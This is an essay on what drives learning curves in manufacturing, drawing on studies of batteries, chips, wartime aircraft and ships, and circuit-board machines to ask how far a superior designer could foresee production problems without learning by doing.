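Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025) estimated learning in the electric car battery industry, where designs were changing quickly. The batteries became almost 90% cheaper between 2010 and 2020. Their paper, *Drive Down the Cost*, covers 2013 to 2020 and 13 countries that accounted for about 95% of worldwide electric car sales.

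Battery makers keep their costs secret, so Barwick and colleagues worked backwards from car prices. They estimated how buyers respond to prices and used this to infer each carmaker's profit margin. They inferred the battery suppliers' margins from a model of bargaining between suppliers and carmakers. They then subtracted both margins and the cost of the rest of the car from the car's price to get the cost of the battery, and checked the results against industry reports and trade data.

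They still had to deal with reverse causation, since an efficient battery maker sells more and so gains more experience. To do this, they used differences in experience that came from government policy. For example, Norway paid buyers of electric cars much more than most countries did, so a supplier whose batteries went into cars sold there gained experience for reasons unrelated to its efficiency. If these suppliers' costs fell faster, experience was probably the cause.

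Another source of variation was a Chinese rule that, from January 2016 to June 2019, limited subsidies to cars with batteries from approved producers, all of them Chinese. The share of electric models in China with Chinese batteries rose from under 70% to nearly 90%. Over the same period, prices adjusted for features such as size and range fell faster for cars with batteries from the two largest Chinese suppliers than for cars with foreign batteries. Outside China, where the rule did not apply, the share of models with Chinese batteries rose from almost nothing in 2016 to 11% in 2020. One would expect this pattern if the protected producers had become better at making batteries, though larger plants could have contributed.

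Barwick and colleagues estimated a learning rate of 7.5% for battery production, after allowing for plant size, material prices, technological progress and experience in assembling cars. Learning by doing in battery production accounted for 35.5% of the fall in cost, and technological advances for 39.9%. The rest came from car assembly, battery chemistry, materials and larger plants. Barwick and colleagues have since revised the learning rate to 9.2%.

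This method deals with reverse causation better than a plot does, but it depends on several layers of modelling, and the revision shows that the result is somewhat sensitive to them. Technological progress is also hard to control for. Barwick and colleagues collected counts of each supplier's patents to do this, but much of the research that improves a production process never leads to a patent, so some of it may appear in the results as learning by doing.

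Barwick and colleagues also describe what battery makers have to learn. Cell production has hundreds of settings that affect one another, and tiny impurities can ruin a batch. When Tesla and Panasonic opened their Nevada factory in 2017, it scrapped 80 to 90% of what it made, and getting that down to 15% took years. Yield therefore rose from between 10 and 20% to 85%, which would cut the cost of each good cell by a factor of about four to eight if the cost of processing each cell stayed the same. Barwick and colleagues cite a 2018 Boston Consulting Group report, which found that engineers had to adjust the settings by experience because they could not rely on known physical relationships.

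### How much volume there is to replace

These results suggest that making more units lowers costs less than it first appears. At a learning rate of 7.5%, cost halves after about nine doublings of production, and at 9.2% after about seven. Davidson and Hadshar assumed between one and five doublings for robots, partly based on plots that don't separate experience from other causes of progress. In the earlier calculation, where the number of robots was at first on course to double in a year, a thousandfold increase took 3.9 years if cost halved every three doublings. It takes about seven years if cost halves every nine. The smaller effect of volume doesn't make an industrial explosion slower overall, because the other causes of progress would still operate, and plentiful AI researchers might greatly speed up some of them.

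Suppose a product follows a 20% curve, so that its cost falls from 100 to 11 by unit 1,000, and that experience and time each account for half of the fall in logarithmic terms. Either one alone would bring the cost down to 33. A superior designer who knew at the start everything that could be learned from making the thousand units could make the first one for 33 instead of 100. The remaining fall, from 33 to 11, would come with time and would not depend on the designer's own production.

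A designer could not necessarily achieve the cost reductions in the time trend immediately. Some of them come from cheaper materials and better machines from other companies, whose engineers may have learned to make them by producing them in volume. Foresight about one factory would not supply those. But part of the experience effect comes from research and investment that companies undertook because their output was growing, and a designer could do some of that work in advance.

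Even a perfect experiment, in which a government picked factories at random and doubled their output, would measure only how much current engineers learn from the extra units, not whether they could have learned the same things another way. The Nevada factory's cost curve would look the same whether its engineers learned unrecorded facts about the machines and materials from the cells they scrapped, or were trying settings that a better model of the process would have ruled out.

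## What inside the factory lowers cost?

If costs fall because companies do more engineering, research or investment as their output grows, a better designer might supply some of these directly. Several researchers have used company and government records to find out what people were doing while costs fell.

### Engineers who work on yield

Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, conclude that the chip industry's learning curve is "the product of deliberate activities intended to improve yields" rather than a by-product of volume. They find that when a factory introduces a new process, engineers leave the older processes to debug it, which disrupts learning on the older ones. Wafers still run through the older lines, so if people learned automatically from volume, the engineers' absence should hardly matter.

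But the engineers need wafers to examine. If a team can investigate at most 20 failed batches a week, a factory with 200 failed batches a week will learn no faster than one with 20, but a factory with only two will learn more slowly. A superior designer who could investigate all 200 might learn ten times as much from the same output, which is the kind of advantage Davidson had in mind.

Chipmakers often develop a process at one site and then move it to the factory that will use it. Hatch and Mowery found that some of what engineers learn during development applies only at the site where they learned it, so the company loses it in the move. Companies introduced new processes more successfully when they had facilities dedicated to development, when these were close to the factory, and when both sites had the same equipment.

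Matching equipment helps, which suggests that engineers lose knowledge of particular machines when they move to a new site. If they were losing their general understanding, identical machines would make little difference, because the chemistry is the same at both sites. A designer would also need to know these facts about particular machines. Companies can reduce the loss by buying the same machines for the new site, so that more of what engineers learned at the old one still applies.

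### Research and expected sales

In other industries, much of the research that lowers costs may not draw on production. In *What's Experience Got to Do With It?*, Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000) fitted learning curves to 221 specialty chemicals from one Fortune 500 company, using detailed records of costs and research that the company's staff helped them interpret. Costs were most strongly related to production experience for chemicals the company had singled out for specific projects, particularly research into how to make them. For the most part, production experience neither prompted nor informed this research.

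Cumulative output still mattered, because the company used past sales to judge future ones. Suppose a research project costs $100,000 and would save $1 per kilogram. It is worth doing for a chemical with expected sales of 500,000 kilograms, but not for one with expected sales of 50,000. If the company expects its past bestsellers to keep selling, it will do the research on those, and their costs will fall. On a plot of cost against cumulative output, this looks like learning by doing, even if the chemists learned nothing from the plant.

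If this explanation is right, volume lowers costs by making research profitable. If a designer could do the same project for $1,000, it would be worthwhile for both chemicals, and for any other with expected sales above 1,000 kilograms. The designer also wouldn't have to wait for output to accumulate, because a company can estimate the sales of a product it has never made.

One company's chemicals may not be typical, and some of its projects may have started with trouble in the plant. But there is similar evidence from a much wider range of products in India, where company law requires firms to report the quantity and price of each product they sell. Dosi, Grazzi and Mathew (2017) used these reports for 1988 to 2012 in *The cost-quantity relations and the diverse patterns of "learning by doing"*. The relation between price and cumulative quantity differed greatly between products, and quite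 a few products rose in price as production accumulated. Dosi and colleagues suspect that firms were improving those products instead of making them more cheaply. The relation also varied with how much firms spent on research and equipment. The researchers take this as a sign that learning depends on deliberate effort as well as repetition.

Dosi and colleagues had to use prices because firms that make several products rarely know the cost of each. They could compare the two in single-product firms, where unit cost explained more than 90% of the variation in price. Price is therefore a reasonable substitute for cost, but their explanation for the rising prices is still a conjecture.

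### New equipment

American shipyards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a standard design, during the Second World War. The yards' rapid productivity gains became a textbook case of learning by doing, partly because of Leonard Rapping's 1965 article "Learning and World War II Production Functions". As Mishina recounts, Rapping found that cumulative output explained the gains better than the passage of time did. When he included both in the equation, time no longer had a statistically significant effect.

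Peter Thompson later found records that earlier researchers had not used. In a draft of *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (1997), Thompson showed that output per worker at Calship, one of the largest yards, rose along with capital per worker. The ships also got worse by Thompson's measure of quality, the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew. The version published in 2001 gave learning a larger role than the draft had. It found that new capital accounted for about half of the productivity growth that others had credited to learning, and that the fall in quality accounted for only a small part.

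Some arithmetic shows how easily capital can pass for learning. A common way to model production is

output per hour = A·(K/L)^(1/3)

where K is capital, L is hours of labour, and A covers everything else, including knowledge. If capital per hour doubles while A stays the same, output per hour rises by 26%, so each ship takes 21% fewer hours. A yard that doubled its capital per hour each time its cumulative output doubled would therefore appear to have a learning rate of 21%, even if nobody in it had learned anything.

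A designer with enough money could order the cranes and welding machines before building the first ship, but would have to know which ones to order. The yards may have learned this by seeing where early ships were delayed, and a correlation between capital and productivity cannot rule that out.

Equipment also cannot explain every improvement. According to Chicago Booth's *Capitalisn't*, defects per car fell by more than 80% in eight weeks at a car plant that the economists Levitt, List and Syverson studied. That is little time to install new machinery. Boeing's B-17 plant kept improving for more than two years after most of its equipment was in place.

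### New situations

Boeing had made 96% of its wartime investment in the B-17 plant by the end of 1942. It had equipped the plant to build 75 airplanes a month, yet the plant delivered 362 in March 1944. Mishina examined the usual explanations for the fall in labour hours and found that few fit. The airplane didn't become simpler, because most of the 1,549 design changes came from the battlefield and many added weapons. The workers didn't become more skilled either. Experienced men enlisted or became supervisors, and Boeing replaced them with whoever it could hire. It had fewer than 1,000 female employees in 1941 and 16,000 by early 1944, so most of the workers behind the plant's best results had worked in a factory for only a year or two.

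Mishina's explanation is that airplanes moved through the plant faster. The number of airplanes in the plant at any time equals monthly output multiplied by the average number of months each one spends there. In late 1942 that average was 1.48 months, and at that rate an output of 362 a month would have required room for about 536 unfinished airplanes. By 1944 the average had fallen to 0.48 months, so the same output required room for about 174.

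Workers had spent most of the time saved on waiting, moving things or correcting mistakes. Assembly took about 80% of direct labour, and much of that went on reworking parts that did not fit. Boeing used templates, illustrated instructions and stricter procedures to make parts more uniform. It also divided the airplane into more sections so more people could work on it at once without getting in each other's way. This left less slack between sections, and managers had to coordinate deliveries much more closely. The purchasing group that kept track of outside suppliers grew from six people to 130.

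Mishina therefore thinks that the managers who controlled the flow of work did most of the learning, and that they learned when rising output gave them new problems. To test this, he compared three measures of experience: elapsed time, cumulative output, and the highest monthly output the plant had reached so far. The third, which he calls a measure of "learning by stretching", rises only when a plant does something it has never done before. When he included the highest output in the equation, cumulative output had no significant effect. Each doubling of the highest output cut labour hours by about 30%, on top of a 17% saving for each doubling of current output.

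The test is weaker than it looks. Output reached a new high in nearly every one of the 31 months in which production grew, so current output and highest output had a correlation of 0.996. Mishina could separate them only by using the nine months in which Boeing cut production. Boeing was also converting the plant to build the B-29 then, which could have raised labour hours even if people were still learning. Hours per airplane also kept falling until August 1944, five months after output peaked, although Mishina's equation implies they should have started rising in April. Nor does Mishina's result fit the wider wartime data that Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer collected, including those on Ford's armoured cars.

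In a comment published with Mishina's chapter, Ross Thomson questions whether record output causes learning. If managers learn how to move airplanes through the plant faster, both output and productivity rise, and record output is then a result of learning. Thomson thinks learning and record output probably reinforce each other. He also points out that people have reasons to learn even when output is constant.

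Mishina contrasts Boeing's approach with Ford's at Willow Run, Michigan, where Ford tried to plan high-volume production of another bomber, the B-24, from the start. Ford divided the airplane into about 70 sections, 40% more than Boeing did, and installed permanent steel dies, complex machine tools and moving conveyors. The plant was highly efficient once it was working, but it took far longer than expected to get going because small technical details kept stopping it. The war ended before the plant reached peak capacity.

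Ford's engineers were among the best in the world at mass production and had a great deal of money, so Willow Run is evidence against foresight as people practised it in the 1940s. It is less clearly evidence in favour of volume, because the engineers had to sort out the details before the plant could produce in volume. They must have learned those details from a plant that was running badly, not from thousands of finished bombers.

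### Pressure on capacity

In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2023) gives another reason why rising output might make a factory more productive. A plant with spare capacity can meet a large order by adding a night shift. Adding a shift would be very expensive for a plant that already runs its machines and workers hard, so that plant has more to gain from better methods.

Ilzetzki tested this with monthly records from 61 American aircraft plants, which made 83 models. Ordinary learning curves were misleading in these data because plants with more cumulative production had already been more productive over the preceding twelve months. This suggests that the government gave its orders to plants it expected to deliver. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer attribute half of the wartime fall in costs to experience, but they assume that cost had little effect on orders because military needs drove them.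 Ilzetzki's finding casts some doubt on that estimate.

To get around the problem, Ilzetzki predicted each plant's orders from the production of similar airplanes everywhere else. Demand for fighters depended on the course of the war. In August 1943 the Army Air Forces lost 60 of 376 bombers in a raid on Schweinfurt, beyond the range of escorting fighters, and commanders concluded that bombers needed escorts. Orders for fighters then rose for reasons unrelated to how well any one plant was making them.

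Ilzetzki found that an extra 1% of demand raised the number of airplanes a plant made per hour of labour by about a third of 1% within a year. Productivity measured against both labour and floor space rose by about as much, so larger buildings do not explain the gain. In plants that had used their equipment heavily at the start of the war, the gain in labour productivity was 60% larger than in other plants, and the gain in the combined measure was twice as large. These plants were older on average, but adjusting for age made the difference slightly larger.

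Once Ilzetzki accounted for current production, the effect of cumulative production was very short-lived. Ilzetzki does not think this refutes learning by doing, because the two measures are hard to separate and people may have learned and then forgotten.

Hard-pressed plants sent about 10% of their production hours to outside feeder plants within six months of a rise in demand, while others did not increase their outsourcing. Absenteeism rose less in plants where people already worked long hours, perhaps because managers there tried harder to keep their workers. There is some evidence that plants with high demand were more likely to adopt new production methods, but only if they were short of capacity.

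The most important of the new methods was the assembly line, which carmakers had used for decades. A Ford executive who visited Consolidated Aircraft in San Diego compared how its workers fitted an airplane together to tailoring a suit. According to a postwar study of the industry quoted by Ilzetzki, aircraft makers had not tried assembly lines because they cost too much at peacetime volumes. Managers had given a different reason, insisting that mass production would not work for something with hundreds of thousands of parts. The basic idea was available to anyone, and large orders made it worth using. Adapting it to airplanes was still difficult, as Ford found at Willow Run.

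### Knowing that a fix works and knowing why

Even deliberate effort often fails to improve a factory. In *Behind the Learning Curve*, Lapré, Mukherjee and Van Wassenhove (2000) studied ten years of quality projects at a factory that made steel cord for tyres. They distinguished between learning how to get an improvement, by trying a change on the line and checking the result, and learning why it worked, by establishing what caused the fault.

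Only a quarter of the projects made the factory's waste fall faster, and these had achieved both. The others either had no effect on that rate or slowed it.

A fix that people have seen work can still do harm if they don't know what caused the problem. Suppose wire keeps breaking on one machine, and an operator stops the breaks by slowing the machine down. If the cause is a batch of brittle steel, the operator may keep the machine slow long after that batch is used up, and other machines will still break wire when they get the same steel. The slower speed may also upset a later step whose settings depend on the original speed. Someone who knew the cause could test the steel on arrival and leave the speed alone.

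A superior designer would presumably be much better than present engineers at working out causes, often from data the factory already has. This would strongly support foresight if explanations alone were enough. But in the tyre cord factory, an explanation that nobody had made to work on the line was no better at speeding up the fall in waste than a fix that nobody understood. The projects that helped needed time on real machines, though Lapré and colleagues did not measure how many units each one used. This evidence comes from only one factory, and better minds might produce explanations that need less checking.

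### What each cause needs from production

These causes all tend to operate when output is growing, but they depend on production for different things.

| Cause of lower cost | What it needs from production |
|---|---|
| Engineering to raise yield | Information from faulty units and from the machines that made them |
| Research on the process | Motive, because expected sales must repay it |
| New equipment | Money, and some information about what to buy |
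| Reorganising the flow of work | Information about delays and parts that do not fit |
| Pressure on capacity | Motive, because orders exceed what existing methods can deliver |
| Progress at other companies, such as a supplier's better steel | Nothing |

Lowering cost takes money, motive and information, but only the need for information limits foresight. An investor or a government can supply money before a factory has sold anything. The motive to look for savings depends on how large they are expected to be compared with the cost of finding them, so a designer who made research much cheaper would strengthen it even for products that sell in small numbers.

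This reduces the amount that a designer would have to foresee. In the earlier example, cost falls from 100 to 11 by unit 1,000, and experience alone would bring it down to 33. Suppose that half of the experience effect, in logarithmic terms, comes from new equipment, roughly as Thompson found for Liberty ships. A company that could afford all the equipment at the start, and knew what to buy, would make its first unit for about 58 without any other foresight. Information from production would account only for the fall from 58 to 33. The proportions come from different industries, so the figures are only illustrative. At a chip factory with a new process, the share that depends on information is probably much larger.

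Some of that information could also be calculated. Anyone who knew the size of Boeing's plant and the planned output could have worked out how quickly each airplane had to leave. Other facts were much harder to obtain. Boeing's superintendent of tooling described a worker who used a hand tool when the regular equipment broke down, to keep production on schedule, and caused parts not to fit further down the line. A designer could have guessed that somebody would do this and written a procedure for breakdowns, but without knowing which machine would fail or which parts would be wrong.

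## Could the problems have been predicted?

Judging whether designers could have foreseen a factory's faults requires examining each fault and finding out what the designers knew. Von Hippel and Tyre did this for two circuit-board machines, including the one that failed on yellow boards. They wanted to know whether people can learn about such faults only by doing.

### Two machines and 27 problems

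A large computer manufacturer developed both machines for its own factories, to automate a job that people had done by hand. To attach a chip to a circuit board, the factory puts a tiny dot of solder paste wherever one of the chip's metal legs connects. The paste is about as thick as toothpaste, and a dot can be as small as a full stop. One machine, the solder paste profiler, scans the dots with a laser to check their position, size and shape. The other, a robot arm with a camera called the component placer, sets each chip down so that every leg rests on a dot. The board then goes through an oven, which melts the solder.

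Separate engineering groups built the two machines, and different factories used them first. When the study began, the profiler had been in service for 18 months and the placer for two years. Von Hippel and Tyre interviewed the engineer responsible for each machine and the technician who ran it. They counted every problem that people had noticed after installation, considered serious enough to fix, and traced to a cause.

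Five of the 27 problems surprised nobody. For example, the developers had not found a way for the placer to handle every board without extra set-up, and had agreed with the users to deal with that later. The other 22 surprised both developers and users. One was that the placer could not pick up parts with tilted heat sinks, because its developers had not known that such parts existed.

Factory staff were the first to notice all 22 problems, usually because the machine had stopped working properly under some condition. Faults were easier to find in the factory than in the laboratory. Von Hippel and Tyre attribute this to interference finding, in which running the machine in the factory turns a hidden mismatch into an obvious symptom that engineers can trace to its cause.

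### What the designers knew

For each surprise, von Hippel and Tyre used the diagnosis to identify the information that would have let the engineers avoid the problem. They then found out where that information was while the engineers were designing the machine.

| Information that would have prevented the problem | Profiler | Placer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers had it but did not use it | 5 | 5 | 10 |
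| It existed in the factory, but designers did not know it | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| The machine's users created it after installation | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Other engineers created it after installation | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 13 | 22 |

The placer's designers knew that the boards would have solder paste on them, but they tested with adhesive tape because using solder in the laboratory would have meant complying with costly rules on hazardous materials. In the factory, components slid sideways as the robot arm pressed them down. The paste sat in small mounds that were firm enough to push a component aside if its legs landed on the slopes instead of the tops.

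Some information, such as the fact that some boards were yellow, existed in the factory but never reached the designers. Early in the project, factory staff had sent the designers sample boards that all happened to be green, and the designers assumed, without really thinking about it, that every board was green. In all five cases of this kind, interviewees said the factory could easily have provided the information if anyone had thought to ask for it or offer it.

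Some months after the profiler arrived, other engineers slightly thinned the solder mask, the plastic film on top of the boards. They wanted a more even coating of flux, a chemical that helps solder stick. The profiler's measurements suddenly became unreliable. It located the surface of a board by reflecting a laser off it, and more of the light was now passing through the film and reflecting off metal inside the board.

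The remaining five problems arose because the machines' users changed their minds about what they wanted. Von Hippel notes that in these cases the machines were working exactly as originally specified. For example, the placer's operators had to correct the positions of parts very often and found it tedious to retype the coordinates. They discovered a command, several layers down in a menu, that moved a part by a chosen amount, and they asked the developers for a more convenient version.

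### What a better designer could have done

Von Hippel and Tyre did not study how a superior designer would have fared, so any answer has to be an inference from their cases. Where the designers already had the information, the remedy would have been better reasoning. Some of the slipping problem is simple mechanics. If a leg presses down with force F on a smooth slope at an angle θ to the horizontal, the slope pushes it sideways with force

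S = F·tan θ

On a 30° slope the sideways push is 58% of the downward force. If the chip is slightly off to one side, all of its legs land on the same side of their dots, so the pushes add up. An engineer who thought of this could have worked it out on paper.

The calculation ignores friction and assumes that the paste is firm enough not to squash. The designer would have had to look up the paste's firmness or test it by pressing a spare component onto a few real dabs. Foresight would then have replaced the failure in the factory with a small experiment. Other cases may have been harder to predict. Von Hippel and Tyre say the chain of cause and effect was often subtle, but they do not rate the difficulty of each case.

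For the five problems where the factory had the information, even a better designer would have had to ask for it or measure it. Von Hippel (2005), returning to the yellow boards in *Users' Low-Cost Innovation Niches*, argues that the designers' omission was not poor practice, because so much information was potentially relevant. Asking about all of it would also take up the factory staff's time, however skilled the designer. A thousand questions at five minutes each would take the staff 83 hours.

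But a designer who had chosen a camera would only have needed to ask about the few properties of a board that affect the camera's image, such as colour, brightness and gloss. The designer could have covered these by requesting one sample of every board in use, without having to guess that yellow would be the problem. A similar request for parts would probably have revealed the tilted heat sinks.

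Changes made after installation are harder to predict. To foresee the thinner solder mask, the profiler's designer would have had to guess that other engineers would be unhappy with the flux and choose that remedy. It would have been easier to work out how thin the mask could get before the laser readings failed, and to make sure nobody went below that limit without consulting the profiler's engineers. Enforcing the limit would require authority over the production line, or at least cooperation from the people who run it.

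Some of the users' requests were more predictable than others. A trial with several real board designs might have revealed how often operators would have to correct positions, because that depended on the machine and the boards. Calculating what people will want once they have used something is much harder. Von Hippel cites a 1986 study by Hauschildt of 308 firms choosing a computer, in which the firms kept revising their goals as they learned what was possible. But a factory can operate with an awkward menu, so requests of this kind probably matter less to yield than a chip that slides off its solder.

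A superior designer who did all of this perfectly might have prevented up to 17 of the 22 surprises: the ten that needed better reasoning, the five that needed questions or samples, and the two that came from other engineers' changes. Von Hippel and Tyre are less optimistic. They think engineers can eventually get a machine right for a factory that stays the same, but probably only through learning by doing. They suggest that "one can never get it right" where users keep learning and changing things.

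They regard field use as the default way to find faults, and think substitutes such as fuller simulation are worth paying for only when failures are expensive enough. The slipping components fit this view well, because the designers could have tested with real solder but decided it cost too much. Cheaper analysis would change that calculation, but it would not reduce the cost of handling hazardous materials.

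Even without such a designer, finding the faults did not take very long. Most of the mismatches that already existed at installation were found within a month, and users' revised wishes emerged over the next few months. Von Hippel and Tyre do not report how many boards the machines processed in that time. But a camera that cannot handle yellow will fail on one of the first yellow boards, so the variety of boards exposes the fault. A short trial with one board of every type might have found it as reliably as a month of production.

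### Diagnosing a fault from a distance

Predicting a fault should usually be harder than explaining one that has already happened, because a symptom is a large clue. Tyre and von Hippel studied how engineers diagnosed the same 27 problems and found that even explaining them was difficult from a distance. The engineers could understand the problem without seeing it for themselves in only two cases. They had to visit the factory in all but six, even though the trip from the laboratory meant two to three hours of driving.

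The engineers moved their work from one site to the other 61 times. On 53 of these visits, they went mainly to look at things, run tests or use equipment. Discussion was an important part of the other eight.

In one case, the placer's users complained that components were drifting out of position. The engineer tried to diagnose the problem by telephone and concluded that the users must be programming the machine wrongly, which they denied. When he finally visited, he immediately saw that two screws on the camera head had worked loose. He said, "The problem is not whether the data exists, but what constitutes data". Anyone in the factory could have seen the loose screws, but the users did not know that they had anything to do with the drift.

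A fault in the profiler took much longer to find. Its readings were also drifting, and the engineer had to move between the laboratory and the factory seven times. Tests at the factory did not reveal the cause, and neither did a new test suggested by experts at an outside laboratory. Back in her own laboratory, she went through the results again and noticed signs that a coupling inside the machine was worn. She already knew how to take the machine apart and recognise wear, but until then she had no reason to look there.

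A superior designer might have solved the case of the loose screws by telephone. The users' complaint could have had hundreds of technical causes, but the designer could have ranked them and asked the users to check the most likely ones. Tyre and von Hippel accept that the users could easily have checked the screws if the engineer had asked. Sensors and cameras could also replace many of the visits engineers made to look at something. The worn coupling is a harder case because the clues came from new tests on the actual machine, and each test depended on what the engineer had learned from the previous one.

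Both faults also developed while the machines were running. The engineer had sealed the screws with a locking adhesive and assumed they were secure. Any good designer knows that screws loosen and couplings wear, but learning which will fail first on a new machine may require running one for a while, though it would not require running a thousand.

### Faults that nobody counted

Two machines from one company are too few to establish what share of problems designers could foresee in general. Von Hippel and Tyre also counted only problems that appeared after installation, so the 27 exclude any problems the designers had foreseen and fixed, or caught in the laboratory. If there were 200 of those, the 22 surprises would be about a tenth of the total, and the designers' foresight would look rather good.

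Leaving out problems that nobody had diagnosed has the opposite effect. Engineers would hardly have predicted a fault that they still could not explain after months of seeing it. The 22 surprises are therefore probably easier to explain, and perhaps easier to foresee, than the factories' full set of problems.

Hindsight makes all of the problems look even easier to predict. Once people know about the yellow boards, it seems obvious to ask what colours a factory uses, but before the failure that was one of thousands of questions the designers might have asked. The same is true of the ten cases in which the designers "had" the information. They knew that solder paste forms mounds, but they also knew many other things about the boards, nearly all of which turned out not to matter.

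The classification depends on how far the engineers pursued each cause. Von Hippel and Tyre acknowledge that people can understand a problem at several levels, and they used the level the engineers had worked at. For example, the operators' trouble with coordinates counts as a new wish for a better command. If the engineers had asked why positions needed correcting so often, they might have traced the problem to a property the machine or the boards had from the beginning, which would put it in a different row of the table.

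### The cost of false alarms

A designer who lists every possible problem has not predicted the real ones. Researchers who study software usability have had to deal with this, because they often ask analysts to predict what users will find difficult before anyone tests the program. Cockton and Woolrych (2002), in *Sale Must End*, use two measures of how good such predictions are:

thoroughness = hits / (hits + misses)

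validity = hits / (hits + false alarms)

A hit is a predicted problem that turns out to be real, a miss is a real problem that nobody predicted, and a false alarm is a prediction that turns out to be wrong. Thoroughness is the share of real problems that were predicted, and validity is the share of predictions that were right. Von Hippel and Tyre's cases are all misses, so they are failures of thoroughness. Their study doesn't list the designers' predictions, so nobody can calculate validity for these machines.

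False alarms matter because harmless combinations vastly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose there are a million possible mismatches between a machine and a factory, of which 22 are real. A designer who recognises 20 of the 22, and wrongly suspects one in a thousand of the rest, will list about 1,020 problems. The list will contain 91% of the real problems (its thoroughness), but only 2% of its items will be real (its validity). If each item takes an hour to check, the factory will spend 51 hours for every real fault it finds, and it may prefer to wait for the machine to fail. For half of the list to be real, the designer could wrongly suspect only one harmless combination in 50,000.

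Many false alarms come from not knowing the circumstances. Cockton and Woolrych give the example of misleading messages at the bottom of a screen, which do no harm if users never read them. Similarly, a designer might correctly warn that the placer's camera would fail on purple boards, but the warning would be useless if the factory had no purple boards.

Adding more analysts does not solve the problem. When Cockton and Woolrych combined the predictions of up to 18 analysts, thoroughness rose and then levelled off, while validity kept falling, because one mistaken analyst was enough to put a false alarm on the list. The product of the two measures was highest with seven analysts. Discarding the 13 predictions that only one analyst had made would have removed nine false alarms, but also four real problems. Many copies of a superior designer could have the same difficulty unless they were good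 at ruling out one another's mistakes.

A designer can avoid some of the checking by choosing remedies that cover many possible problems at once, such as a safety margin or a sample of every board.

### Predictions written down in advance

A fairer test of foresight would have designers write down their predictions before anyone installs the machine. In *Falsification testing for usability inspection method assessment*, Woolrych, Cockton and Hindmarch (2004) describe a way to check such predictions. For each of 12 predicted problems with an early version of PowerPoint, they devised tasks that ought to make the problem appear. If users did the tasks without trouble, the prediction was a false alarm. A factory could do the same with a new machine by feeding it whatever the designers thought would make it fail. Somebody would also have to watch the machine in ordinary use, because tests built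 around the predictions cannot find problems the designers didn't predict.

Hospitals have done something similar with failure mode and effects analysis, a method also used in the aerospace and car industries. A team lists the ways each step of a process could go wrong. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) compared one such list with reported incidents. Seven staff at a British cancer centre had spent about 30 hours between them listing 36 possible failures in radiotherapy for lung cancer. Staff had reported 38 incidents over two years, and 25 of these matched something on the list.

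Most of the 13 misses were mundane, including six delays and three problems with appointment times. The manufacturer considered only one, a technical fault, to be unpredictable. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) reports similar results for two hospital teams that examined the use of two antibiotics. The teams had listed the types of failure behind 13 of 22 reported incidents. Seven of the nine they missed were doses patients never received, the most common type of incident. The teams' estimates of how often each failure would happen also bore little relation to the number of reports.

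People had overlooked things they could easily have thought of, which gives some support to the idea that a more systematic mind would do better. But in both studies the teams were analysing existing services, so their lists came partly from memory. Teams predicting the faults of a new process would probably miss more. The reports are also an imperfect standard, because staff do not report everything that goes wrong.

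False alarms are hard to identify from this evidence. If each of Gilmore and Rowbottom's 25 matching incidents corresponds to one listed failure, at least 11 of the 36 failures produced no report in two years. Some of those, such as treating the wrong patient, are rare but serious enough that the team was right to include them.

The lists were also fairly general. The radiotherapy team counted an undeliverable treatment plan as one failure, although it could have many causes. The fault that the manufacturer called unpredictable also made a plan undeliverable, yet Gilmore and Rowbottom counted it as a miss. Whether the team had foreseen it depends on how specific a prediction has to be. The designers of the component placer could have predicted that it would sometimes misplace components, but to prevent the slipping, they would have had to predict that the legs would slide down the sides of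 the solder.

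## How well theory, laboratory work and simulation predict the factory

Laboratory work before production is useful only if what engineers learn there remains true in the factory. In *Knowledge, Integration, and the Locus of Learning*, Pisano (1994) studied 23 projects in which drug companies developed a manufacturing process, and compared each project's emphasis on laboratory experiments with its development time. Projects for drugs made by traditional chemistry tended to finish sooner when they put more emphasis on the laboratory. For biotechnology drugs, which are made using living cells, that emphasis did not seem to affect development time.

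Pisano's explanation is that chemists had deep theoretical and practical knowledge of their processes, whereas people often described biotechnology as more of an art than a science. For example, a factory tank with the same shape as a flask and a thousand times its volume has only a hundred times the surface, so each litre has a tenth as much surface through which to lose heat. A chemist who has measured the heat of a reaction in the flask can calculate how much cooling the tank will need. But living cells also respond to changes in stirring and oxygen, and biotechnologists had much less theory for predicting how.

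Pisano studied only 23 projects, split between two industries, so he could have missed a modest benefit in biotechnology. He also measured development time, not cost or yield. The result still fits the idea that foresight depends on theory, although some of the chemists' knowledge was practical and must have come from running earlier processes.

### Two measurements instead of a search

Atomic layer deposition, a method chipmakers use to coat wafers, is a good example of how much work a theory can save. The machine exposes the wafer to one gas and then another, over and over. The first gas attaches only to free sites on the surface, so the layer stops growing once the sites are full. In the model that Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, uses, if the second gas has plenty of time to react, the growth per cycle is

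g = G·(1 − e^(−kt))

where t is how long the first gas flows, G is the growth when every site is full, and k measures how quickly the sites fill.

Suppose an engineer knows this formula but not G or k. The film grows by 0.632 ångströms per cycle when the gas flows for 0.2 seconds and by 0.865 when it flows for 0.4. According to the formula, the second figure divided by the first is 1 + e^(−0.2k), so k is 5 per second and G is 1 ångström. The engineer can then calculate that 99% of the sites will be full after 0.92 seconds, without testing any other times. *Surrogate models to optimize plasma assisted atomic layer deposition* (2025) reports a similar result for coating deep, narrow features. In the simplest case, data from two experiments were enough to predict the time required to within 5%.

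The calculation fails if the formula is wrong. In one of Yanguas-Gil's simulated processes, a fifth of the sites fill five times more slowly than the rest. The same two measurements would then give 0.542 and 0.758, and the engineer would calculate a G of 0.90 when the true figure is 1. The calculation also fails if conditions change, because k depends on the gas pressure, among other things. If k fell by half, 0.92 seconds would fill only 90% of the sites. A prediction like this needs a formula of the right form, measurements to supply its numbers, and a factory where those numbers stay constant.

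### Does preparation flatten the curve?

Even a good prediction could affect the experience curve in several ways. Pisano described four, which Vidal and Schilling, in *Learning to Be Strategic*, summarise:

| Starting performance | Later learning | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Faster | Engineers built in flexible machines and quality checks, which make improvement easier |
| Better | Slower | Engineers had already solved the easy problems |
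| Better | Unchanged | Engineers chose a better technology |
| Better | Faster | A process based on science replaced a craft, as happened with float glass |

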